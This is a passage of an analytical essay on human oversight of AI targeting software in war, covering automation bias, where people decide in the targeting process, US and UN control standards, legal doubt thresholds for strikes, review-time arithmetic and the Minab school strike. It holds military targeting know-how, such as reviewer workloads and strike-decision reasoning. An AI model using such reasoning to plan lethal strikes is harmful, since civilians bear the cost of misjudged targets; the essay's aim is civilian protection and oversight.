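Governments have promised to train users against automation bias, but there is little evidence that such training works. None of these military experiments assigned only some soldiers to a course, so they cannot show what effect a course has. The West Point results suggest that officers can learn to resist wrong advice, but the curve from the nine-country study suggests that introductory training may not be enough.

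Warning the Australian trainees in general terms that the labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore correct labels as well as incorrect ones. Telling users about a system's typical mistakes would probably work better, because it gives them a reason to doubt some outputs and accept others.

Some experiments support the Army's worry that a long run of success makes people careless. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people followed wrong advice more often when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planting faulty recommendations in exercises might counter this, though any benefit could fade after months of working with a system that is nearly always right.

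Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated car transferred their trust to systems that might be less capable. Officers could likewise transfer their trust in old targeting software to a new model, which is another reason to recertify them after the change. When Tesla updated its driver-assistance software in 2023 to keep drivers attentive, it required no training and offered only a written summary that drivers could skip.

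Research favours displays that make users check a system's output for themselves. A 2025 review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that measures encouraging this independent verification were the most effective against automation bias. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This complicates the Israeli result, in which more information made people readier to accept the software's advice. That helps when the advice is right, but the same explanation could also make people more likely to accept a bad target.

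More information can also overwhelm people. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off, the crew faced so many alerts that they did not recognise the aircraft had stalled. A force choosing between two displays should therefore test both on tired officers under time pressure, with a mix of right and wrong recommendations. It should record each officer's own answer before showing the advice, because otherwise it cannot tell an officer who rejected good advice from one who already agreed with it.

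## Choosing where in the process people decide

Good displays and training help only if the officer can still change what happens. Politicians who promise to keep a "human in the loop" usually mean that somebody will approve each strike. People also decide what the software looks for, where a force may use it and when to switch it off, and these decisions largely determine how hard it will be to judge whether to approve a strike. The table uses software that searches for missile launchers as an example.

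| Point of decision | What people decide | What they can catch | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What counts as a launcher, and how high a score must be to raise a flag | A bad balance between missed launchers and false alarms | Conditions that nobody foresaw, such as new camouflage |
| Approval for use | Whether the evidence justifies issuing the software, and for which tasks | Faults that appear in tests | Faults that appear only in war or after an update |
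| Limits for one operation | Where, when and against what the force may use it | A poor match between the software and this place, such as snow or a crowded town | One mislabelled building inside the permitted area |
| Approval of each recommendation | Whether to strike this target now | Errors visible in the evidence on the screen, and reasons for restraint that are missing from the data | Errors in evidence that the officer and the software share, and patterns across many strikes |
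| Supervision while the system runs | Whether to continue, tighten the limits or stop | Sudden changes, such as a jump in flags from one district | Rare errors that look like ordinary output |

Limits set for a single operation get less attention than the final approval, but some weapons depend on them almost entirely. Summers's *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that automated air defences can complete an engagement without a person's intervention, but only in a narrow range of conditions that a person set beforehand. This works fairly well because few harmless objects in the sky behave like an incoming missile. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns against assuming that it would also work in ground combat or in cities, where software may meet conditions unlike its training data.

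A force that removes later decision points has to rely on the earlier decisions being right. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The operators had no control over the drones, and software trained to find fuel canisters guided them towards a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. These were autonomous weapons, not decision aids, and by then nobody could have rejected the target or called the drone back.

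The final approval is also the best place to weigh things that no designer could have known. In British targeting doctrine, Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop supplying the force with intelligence, and the policy adviser's answer may change from one week to the next.

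Wood and Rebera add cases in which an enemy soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He is a lawful target, but seeing him may make a person hesitate even if they were not looking for a reason to. They argue that nobody could train a targeting system on every such factor. However, the officer has to see the soldier to react this way, and a row in a ranked list of targets would not show that he was bathing.

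### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not specify which of these points matters most. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, explains in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. The directive also leaves open where and how people should exercise their judgement.

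The directive is deliberately vague about what counts as "appropriate" judgement. In 2018 the US government told other states that the term was flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The directive does put some judgement early in the process, since senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces receive them.

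The directive covers weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those whose own software finds and ranks targets for the operator. A separate program such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to assign to ordinary aircraft, seems to fall largely outside the directive. Commanders who use Maven must still obey the law of armed conflict, which, according to CNN, makes them responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI. In a 2025 study cited in InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute insisted on distinguishing autonomous weapons from decision-support systems but acknowledged that both change people's role in targeting.

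The 2023 text still appears to be in force. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) treated it as current on 16 September 2026. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) had argued that the department's definitions needed an update. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the same month that Hegseth had ordered a new office to be created to manage unmanned systems, which changes the organisation but not the rule on human judgement.

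Critics worry about how easily that rule could change. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the department could rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Tsotniashvili makes the same complaint in Small Wars Journal (2026) and adds that officials can also reinterpret or waive such directives. A statute would last longer, but it would need clearer wording to be much more useful.

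### "Meaningful human control" and the UN talks

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Technology and Society, explains that supporters of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons oppose using them beyond meaningful human control. Its full title offers "meaningful human certification" as an alternative, which would put more weight on approval for use.

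"Control" suggests that a person can still affect a particular attack. "Judgment", in the American phrase, could refer to a decision somebody made months earlier about where to allow the weapon. The two phrases, neither of which has an agreed definition, would therefore lead to different rules for, say, a drone that loses contact with its operator after launch.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in 2026. The chair's 2025 working draft combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. In August 2026, Moffett reports, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by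 which they meant the autonomous targeting of humans.

An agreement of this kind would probably not cover most of the software that commanders now use, because the draft concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that produces 1,000 recommendations for an exhausted officer to approve does not fit that description.

### The white van

Santoro argues that, in combat, last-minute approval is the least reliable way to correct a system's errors. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but provides little other information. Any white van might belong to a plumber or carry explosives. Operators would look for further cues, such as how the van moves, when it appears, whether it is near a known threat and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area.

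Santoro disputes the usual conclusion that a person must decide on the spot. He argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide an operator, engineers can build them into a model. If the operator is instead relying on intuition distorted by stress and fatigue, that intuition is a poor basis for killing someone. He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is new, arguing that a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive operational data is unlikely to be easier for a tired person with seconds to decide.

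The van example also involves a choice between missing real threats and attacking harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 500 white vans carry explosives. On a strict setting, the software flags five of the dangerous vans and one harmless van. On a looser setting, it flags nine dangerous vans and 30 harmless ones. Loosening the setting would find four more bombs and put 29 more innocent drivers at risk.

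If each operator made this choice alone, a frightened sergeant might accept the looser setting while a calmer one refused it. Santoro wants senior people to settle the balance in advance, in line with doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, and stop it if necessary. He would also extend graded accountability to the people who design and buy the system.

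He is right about who should set the balance. The risk to those drivers is a matter of policy, and an operator who sees one van at a time cannot know how many harmless vans the force has already hit. But no single setting chosen during design would suit both an empty desert road and a market street. Senior commanders also need to set limits for each operation and stop anyone from loosening them when targets run short, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

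His argument against individual approval is weaker. He offers no experiments to support it, and the West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice within seconds when they could see the aircraft for themselves. His claim also applies only to an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and a good approval process would give the operator more.

### The ridgeline

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour battle and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

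Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, still argues that a person should make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from context and social cues. He argues that software only compares pixels with statistical patterns, and that more data will not enable it to infer intent.

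Ramos's own case counts against this argument, because an experienced leader who was on the spot with elite soldiers, air support and working radios still misjudged the situation. Santoro could reasonably reply that he distrusts exactly this kind of judgement, made under stress and fatigue. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

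But a fully automated decision might have failed too. All of Ramos's information supported firing, so a machine with only that information would probably have recommended it as well. He needed another source, such as a reliable display of where his own side's soldiers were. It could have helped either a person or a machine, but somebody would have had to arrange for it before the battle.

The case of the child by the road is harder for Santoro. Wood and Rebera side with Ramos because they think people notice what matters in a situation in ways that nobody can turn into rules. They write that engineers would probably encode this ability if they could. Santoro assumes the opposite when he says that useful cues can go into a model. Neither position settles the matter. Neural networks already learn patterns that nobody can state as rules, but that does not show that they can learn what a crouching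 child intends. An infantryman can also shout, wait and see what the child does, which a classifier looking at one image cannot do.

The value of a late human decision therefore depends on what that person can see or do that the system cannot. Ramos's soldiers on a street may have a great deal to add. An officer at a headquarters hundreds of miles away, looking at the software's summary of its own evidence, may have almost nothing to add, and Santoro's criticism applies almost fully to that officer. The staff can help by giving the officer a second source, more time or the authority to order another look.

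### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, heard testimony on this problem. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, none representing the Pentagon or a company that supplies it. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a governance institute and a university ethics centre.

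Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." As Oliverio reports, she doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The person who makes the final decision may lack the time or information to challenge the system.

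Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA was concerned that when everything happens so fast, it can be hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really thought about a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, advised the commission not to focus only on how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can audit its decisions.

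This was testimony from critics, and it does not establish how carefully American officers reviewed any actual strike. Hegseth gave senators the Pentagon's public answer, according to CNN: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That could be true without answering Mysyshyn's point that a person can make every decision and still be unable to catch a mistake. Congress cannot easily check whether humans are making the decisions. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, and that he was not looking for it.

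A force could collect better evidence fairly easily by having the software record how long each officer spends on each recommendation, which source material they open and how often they reject one. If an officer approves 1,000 recommendations and rejects none, either the software is very accurate or the officer is not really checking. The staff could find out which by inserting a few deliberately false recommendations and withdrawing them before anyone could act on them.

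Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from May and June 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for additional review, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require that operators be able to shut a system down. Nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but none defines it comprehensively. They also do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, or at which stage human judgement matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to guarantee "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but gives no figure.

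Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members of the House introduced a bill in July that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" would let the department choose the easiest of the three. A more promising clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, which would give the person approving the strike evidence that the software did not already have. The bill exempts missile defence, where such a check would usually take too long.

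### How many minutes each target gets

Figures from the Iran war give some idea of the time involved. According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. In a court filing, Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, with slightly more munitions than targets. Stanley (2026) also told Congress that the department had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region.

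If one officer had to approve 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, the officer would have about 86 seconds for each, with no time to eat or sleep. Twenty reviewers each working one 12-hour shift would have 240 hours in total, or a little over 14 minutes per recommendation. If each recommendation needed two independent reviews, there would be about seven minutes for each review.

None of this shows how long American reviewers took. The Pentagon has not said how many there were, and planners had probably examined many fixed sites before the war began. But a commander can do the same calculation before an operation. If every target needed an hour of drone footage, 1,000 targets would require 84 analysts each working a 12-hour shift. At the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each suspect, one person could get through all 1,000 in under six hours, so a signed approval may involve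 very little scrutiny.

Fourteen minutes is also only an average. If judgement is a finite resource, as Wood and Rebera hold, a reviewer will judge less well in the last hour of a shift than in the first. They say that a nap is sometimes the right operational decision, and that a novice may use a lot of judgement on a case that a veteran settles almost immediately. A commander should therefore give the hardest cases to experienced people early in their shifts.

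Giving every target the same review time, about 14 minutes, would be wasteful. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are for radar sites and missile batteries far from any homes, and 100 are for buildings in towns. If the reviewers spend five minutes on each remote site, they will have 99 minutes for each building. That is enough to study an hour of footage, consult a second source and consider whether a lawful strike would be wise.

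The weak point is the sorting, because an old record that wrongly lists an occupied building as an isolated military site will put it in the five-minute group. To catch such errors, the staff could pick 20 of the 900 at random and check them as thoroughly as the buildings. The other 880 would still get five minutes each, and the 120 long checks would get about 83 minutes each. One day's sample would be too small to prove much, but after a week with no errors in 140 checks, the staff could be 95% confident that the error rate in the quick group was below about 2%, provided that conditions had stayed the same. With 900 targets a day, that could still mean 18 mistakes daily, so the commander might well want a larger sample.

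Some of the reviewers' time should go to the earlier decision points. Taking two of the 20 reviewers off approvals for a day would free 24 hours of work and reduce the average time per recommendation from about 14 minutes to 13. Those two could compare old records with recent images, or work out which districts the software should not cover. Finding one bad entry that had produced 30 recommendations would save about seven hours of reviews, so they would have to find four such entries to make up the 24 hours. Finding even one could be worthwhile, because hurried reviewers might have approved some of those 30 recommendations.

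Sometimes there will be more cases than reviewers have time to check. Twenty reviewers who need 83 minutes for each hard case can handle about 120 of them a day alongside the quick checks. If the software proposes 300 hard cases, the commander can find more reviewers, drop some of the easier targets or leave most of the hard ones until later in the week. Approving all 300 today would put the people in those buildings at higher risk, and the commander may not be entitled to accept that risk.

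## Deciding on a single recommendation

Suppose one of those hard cases reaches a brigade commander at noon. The software has marked a two-storey house on the edge of a town as an enemy command post and recommends bombing it. After allowing for how rare command posts are among houses, the intelligence staff put the probability that the label is right at 0.85. If it is right, the bomb would endanger two civilians who work there. If it is wrong, the house is a home and 12 people live in it. (All these figures are invented.)

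### Whether the house is a lawful target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The protocol binds 174 states. The United States is not one of them but generally accepts this definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

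A tank is a military objective by nature. A house becomes one only if the enemy uses it, or is going to use it, for military purposes, and it regains its protection when that stops. The commander therefore needs to know whether the enemy's officers are in the house now. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, contrast live drone video of an insurgent leader entering a building with an informant's days-old report that he would be there. They add that disrupting enemy communications achieves less when the enemy has a backup system. Software that recognises antennas on a roof may not show whether the enemy still uses the house or whether destroying it would matter.

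### How much doubt the law allows

Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, attackers must presume that it is not. Read literally, this rule would prohibit the strike if there were a 15% chance that the house is a home.

Few military lawyers read it that way. Schmitt and Schauss report that the protocol's negotiators rejected proposals to specify what would rebut the presumption that a person is a civilian, and did not settle how much doubt is permissible. In practice, states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. Under Britain's 2004 manual, a person is presumed to be a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

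The American position has moved closer to the protocol. According to the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains how the department reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. They may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target and reduce the risk to civilians. Speculation alone does not justify an attack, so they may not attack a man simply because he is of military age.

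| Point | Additional Protocol I | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in case of doubt | Civilian status | Civilian status, since 2023 |
| Attacking despite some doubt | The text does not specify how much doubt bars an attack | Expressly allowed, on conditions |
| Verifying the target | "Everything feasible" | "Feasible precautions", without the word "all" |
| Choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage | Attack the one least dangerous to civilians | Not accepted as customary law (2016 edition of the manual) |

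Before the revision, two members of Congress complained that leaving out "all" dangerously lowers the standard. Some American military lawyers have the opposite worry. In Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), Charles Dunlap called the new presumption a mistake that could endanger both civilians and troops. Another lawyer, in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, objected that Pentagon lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status but cannot say how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

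Those lawyers have no official figure to consult, because neither the protocol nor the American or British manual sets a numerical threshold. The American manual expressly rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". US forces in Iraq carried cards requiring "reasonable certainty" about a target, and a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, but neither phrase came with a percentage. A commander may set a threshold, such as 95%, based on her own risk tolerance, but she should not tell her staff that the law requires it or that reaching it makes a strike lawful.

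### The reasonable commander

Courts apply a test of reasonableness instead. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Its judges held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. Under this test, the commander must honestly believe that the house is a command post, as good faith requires, and her belief must also be one that a competent commander in her position could have held.

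In a criminal trial, doubt favours the accused. According to the ICTY, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An acquittal therefore does not prove that the attacker gave civilians the benefit of the doubt before attacking.

Legal scholars have tried to explain what makes a belief reasonable. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, borrows from American law on police searches. He would require little information before an attack on obvious military equipment, but the equivalent of "probable cause" before an attack on an object that civilians normally use. At 0.85, the house would probably meet this standard. Adil Haque would require the evidence of military status to clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and to be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. The house might fail the reliability requirement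 if the 0.85 came from a single blurred photograph.

Schmitt and Schauss themselves reject any fixed threshold. They would let an attacker accept more uncertainty about a more valuable target, and express this as an inequality:

Value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > harm from a mistaken attack × probability of causing that harm

They rightly warn against applying the inequality mechanically. If the target were valuable enough, the left side could be larger even when the house was more likely to be a home. But a commander could hardly believe honestly, let alone reasonably, that a building was a command post if she thought it was probably something else. It is safer to use the inequality to demand more certainty about minor targets than to accept less certainty about major ones.

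### What more the staff can find out

A commander with a reasonable belief still has a duty to verify. The 2023 manual lists precautions that may be feasible, such as reviewing how reliable the information is, checking the location against no-strike lists, and observing the target from a drone or other platform. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

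The staff could first check what evidence the 0.85 for this house is based on and how old that evidence is. McCullough warns in the Lieber Institute article that people may drop well-founded doubts when they see a high percentage.

The staff could also watch the house with a drone. Suppose an hour of footage would show couriers or guards at 70% of real command posts but only 5% of homes, and the software has not already used this evidence.

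| Footage shows | Chance of this result | Probability of a command post afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers or guards | 60% | 99% |
| Neither | 40% | 64% |

If the commander strikes only when the footage shows couriers or guards, the chance that she bombs a home falls from 15% to under 1%, but there is about a 25% chance that she leaves a real command post standing, at least until the staff find other evidence. If waiting the hour has few other drawbacks, it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could refuse to wait.

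### Why an expected harm of 3.5 does not settle the matter

It is tempting to judge proportionality by putting both possibilities into one sum:

(0.85 × 2) + (0.15 × 12) = 1.7 + 1.8 = 3.5 civilians

The expected advantage also falls by 15%, because bombing a home brings no military advantage. A staff officer might then argue that the commander should approve the strike, because 85% of the value of destroying a command post still outweighs an expected 3.5 civilian deaths.

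The sum does not establish that anyone has adequately verified the target. If a building is certainly a command post and seven civilians there each have a 50% chance of being killed, the expected harm is again 3.5, but there is no doubt about the target. The duty to verify also depends on what the staff could still learn, which the sum leaves out. It would be the same if a drone were already overhead and nobody had looked at its footage.

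The sum also combines people whom the law treats differently. The two workers would be incidental casualties of an attack on a military objective, so proportionality applies to them. The 12 residents would be victims of an attack on a home, with no military advantage to weigh against their deaths. Averaging the two cases lets the value of a command post offset doubt about whether there is one. *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Schmitt, Articles of War, 2023) likewise treats target verification separately from proportionality.

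Misidentifying a target can also make the harm estimate wrong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), which discusses the Minab school strike, notes that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected almost no civilian deaths.

The commander can make the ordinary proportionality judgement about the two workers. Schmitt and Schauss describe harm as excessive when there is a significant imbalance between it and the advantage, so the harm need not be smaller than the advantage on some common scale. Two deaths would probably not be excessive if the post were directing an enemy brigade's artillery, but they might be if it handled only routine paperwork.

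Lawyers disagree about how to count civilians who may not be there. Suppose there is a one in five chance that ten guests are visiting a house within range of the blast. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply the harm by its probability and count two. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts rejected that method. They would count all ten if the attacker reasonably expected them to be there, and none if their presence was speculative. Counting two seems preferable here because a one in five danger is too serious to ignore, but the commander should still be told that ten people might die.

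The advantage also needs discounting, usually by more than 15%. Schmitt and Schauss multiply the chance of correct identification by the chance that the weapon destroys the target and by a factor for how far its destruction would achieve the desired effect. If the last two were 0.9 and 0.6, the 0.6 perhaps because the enemy has a backup headquarters, the expected advantage would be 46% of its full value (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.6).

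### Chapa on evidence and fact

If the commander bombs the house after careful checks and it turns out to be a home, her decision may have been justified even though the result was not. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) analyses this with a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An action is proportionate in the evidence-relative sense if the evidence available at the time supports it, and in the fact-relative sense if the good it actually does outweighs the harm. Chapa uses the first sense to judge the person and the second to judge the outcome.

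In 1998, for example, the United States fired cruise missiles at a supposed meeting of al-Qaeda leaders at Khost in Afghanistan, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar. The evidence may have justified the strike even though the facts did not, provided that the strike would have been proportionate if the intelligence had been right.

Uncertainty of this kind is much older than machine learning. In the Second World War, half of American bombs typically landed more than 1,200 feet from the target. Laser guidance had cut that distance to about 25 feet by the Vietnam War. Throughout, commanders judged proportionality by what they could reasonably expect a bomb to do. Chapa argues that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, adds new uncertainty because neither users nor developers can predict exactly what a system will output. A commander who relies on a wrong output may misjudge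 both the harm and the advantage, even if she reasons well from her evidence.

Once the recommendation is on her screen at noon, the commander can do little about the quality of the model. Her armed force could have done something earlier, and Chapa concludes that it had a moral duty to, because commanders who intend to act proportionately will cause less harm if their predictions are better. His first remedy is more accurate algorithms and algorithms whose workings users can follow. His second is to teach commanders how deep learning works, so that they can recognise when a system is likely to fail. He thinks practice with the tool is not enough, because a person can become proficient without learning why it fails.

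Chapa's argument for a duty to improve the evidence is convincing, but his claim that machine learning adds uncertainty needs a comparison he does not make. If the software replaces an exhausted analyst who is wrong more often, it may reduce the commander's uncertainty overall. His bombing example also weakens the case for teaching her how the software works. Commanders could allow for inaccurate bombs because testers had measured where they fell, and he accepts that nobody needs to understand optics to use a laser-guided missile. Error rates measured in towns like this one would probably help her more than a course on neural networks, although some technical education would help her notice when those measurements no longer apply.

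### Whether to use numbers at all

There is a strong case against such sums. No agreed unit exists for comparing a civilian's life with a disrupted headquarters, and Schmitt and Schauss consider it impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. The commander also does not expect the bomb to endanger 3.5 people, since it would endanger either two or 12. The figure depends on the estimated probability of 0.85, and if the true probability were 0.70, the expected harm would be 5.0. An officer who wants approval can choose a probability that lowers the figure.

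But the uncertainty remains even if a staff refuses to use numbers, and "probably a command post" can hide a great deal of it. Here more than half of the expected harm, 1.8 of the 3.5, comes from the less likely possibility, which an officer thinking only about the probable command post could easily miss. Numbers also help a staff compare weapons or times of attack. Armed forces already estimate collateral damage from the weapon, the distance from the blast and the density of the population, and use the result to decide who must approve an attack.

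The commander should therefore ask for the numbers but consider the two possibilities separately. A useful briefing would give her the chance that the house is a home, how many people would be at risk in each case, how much the staff trust the 0.85 figure, and what another hour of observation could change. The single figure of 3.5 adds very little to this information.

### Whether the decision can wait

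If the command post has been in the house for two weeks and shows no sign of moving, the commander should take the hour. The ICRC notes that armed forces themselves recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

The decision is harder if the post is directing shells onto one of her companies and no drone can arrive for 40 minutes. The US manual allows decisions "at the speed of relevance" in intense fighting, based on a good-faith assessment of the available information. Some lawyers want to give commanders more room, and Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort among those preparing for large-scale war to narrow legal interpretations they consider unsustainable in such a war. Urgency changes what is feasible, so a strike on the present evidence could be lawful if that evidence includes more than the software's output. But not every target in a large war is urgent, and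 the staff should be able to say what the enemy would do during those 40 minutes.

The commander may also be able to attack the guns directly, jam the post's radios or move the company. Changing how or when she attacks might reduce the harm from a mistake. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests using it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. For this house, night is probably the worst time, because all 12 residents would be at home. A smaller bomb might endanger fewer people, but the house would still have to be a military objective.

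If she approves the strike, someone should keep watching the target for as long as the strike can be called off. The protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the drone arrives early and shows children's washing in the yard and no sign of soldiers, the commander has to reconsider her approval.

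## Catching errors in use: the Minab school strike

Someone who notices washing in the yard of a building that the software has marked as a command post might save one family. The staff should also ask why the software made that mistake and which other homes it has marked for the same reason. They can answer these questions only if somebody has been recording the system's errors since it entered service.

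### Checks on a system in service

While a system is in service, staff need to keep sampling its inputs and outputs, as McCullough recommends in his article for the Lieber Institute. The inputs are easy to neglect. McCullough argues that a program works only with the data it has, while a human analyst is better at guessing that important information is missing. Someone checking the outputs may also miss the gap if they rely on the same record as the software.

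Whoever finds an error should note where and in what conditions it happened, the software version, and the age of the underlying data. Ten unrelated errors are a reason to revise the estimated error rate. But if all ten came from records more than five years old, the staff should stop using such records until someone has rechecked them.

This log also affects the commander's legal position. In McCullough's view, a good test result from before the war stops being a defence once errors start to appear. Under the Rendulic rule, a court would judge the commander on the information available to her, which would then include the error reports.

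Software updates need their own check. McCullough notes that contact with an enemy forces developers to change software quickly, for instance to add new enemy equipment, and that the changed version never gets the long testing the original had in peacetime. Testers can keep a few hundred cases with known answers, including every past mistake, and run the old and new versions on them before switching. That would show whether a fix for mislabelled water tankers had made the software worse at finding launchers. Testers should add fresh cases each time, because engineers may have tuned the new version to the familiar ones.

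McCullough does not say when a unit should stop using a system. Britain's directive requires users to withdraw one that behaves outside acceptable bounds, but someone still has to express those bounds as a number. Suppose the commander's ceiling is 1 error in 500, and the staff thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen recommendations a day. If the system were exactly at the ceiling, the staff would find two or more errors in a day's sample only about once in two months, so two errors in one day would be a reasonable trigger for suspension. If the true rate had jumped to 1 in 50, the chance of reaching that trigger would be about 60% on the first day and 93% within three days. In those three days, the force could have struck about 20 wrong targets at the Iran campaign's average of roughly 340 strikes a day, or about 60 at the pace of its first day.

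Some events, such as an untested update or the discovery of a school on a target list, should therefore lead to suspension without any counting of errors. The suspension can be partial. If the school was listed because of an old record, the staff can set aside every target that depends on a record that old and continue with the others. Commanders should set the conditions for suspension before the operation starts, when nobody is yet demanding more targets.

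### What happened on 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest of the base and the school had its own entrance, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

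The war began on a school day. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) pieces together the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and school staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children when the news reached them. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. Munitions struck the compound at around 10:45, a time The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes to the provincial governor. They hit at least five buildings, and the school collapsed with children still waiting inside.

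Reported death tolls vary. Reuters (2026) quoted an Iranian ambassador who said that 150 students had died. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cited Iranian authorities who put the toll at 175 or more. Journalists also interpret Iranian state media's figure of 168 differently. The Associated Press gives it as the total, but a July CNN report by Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults.

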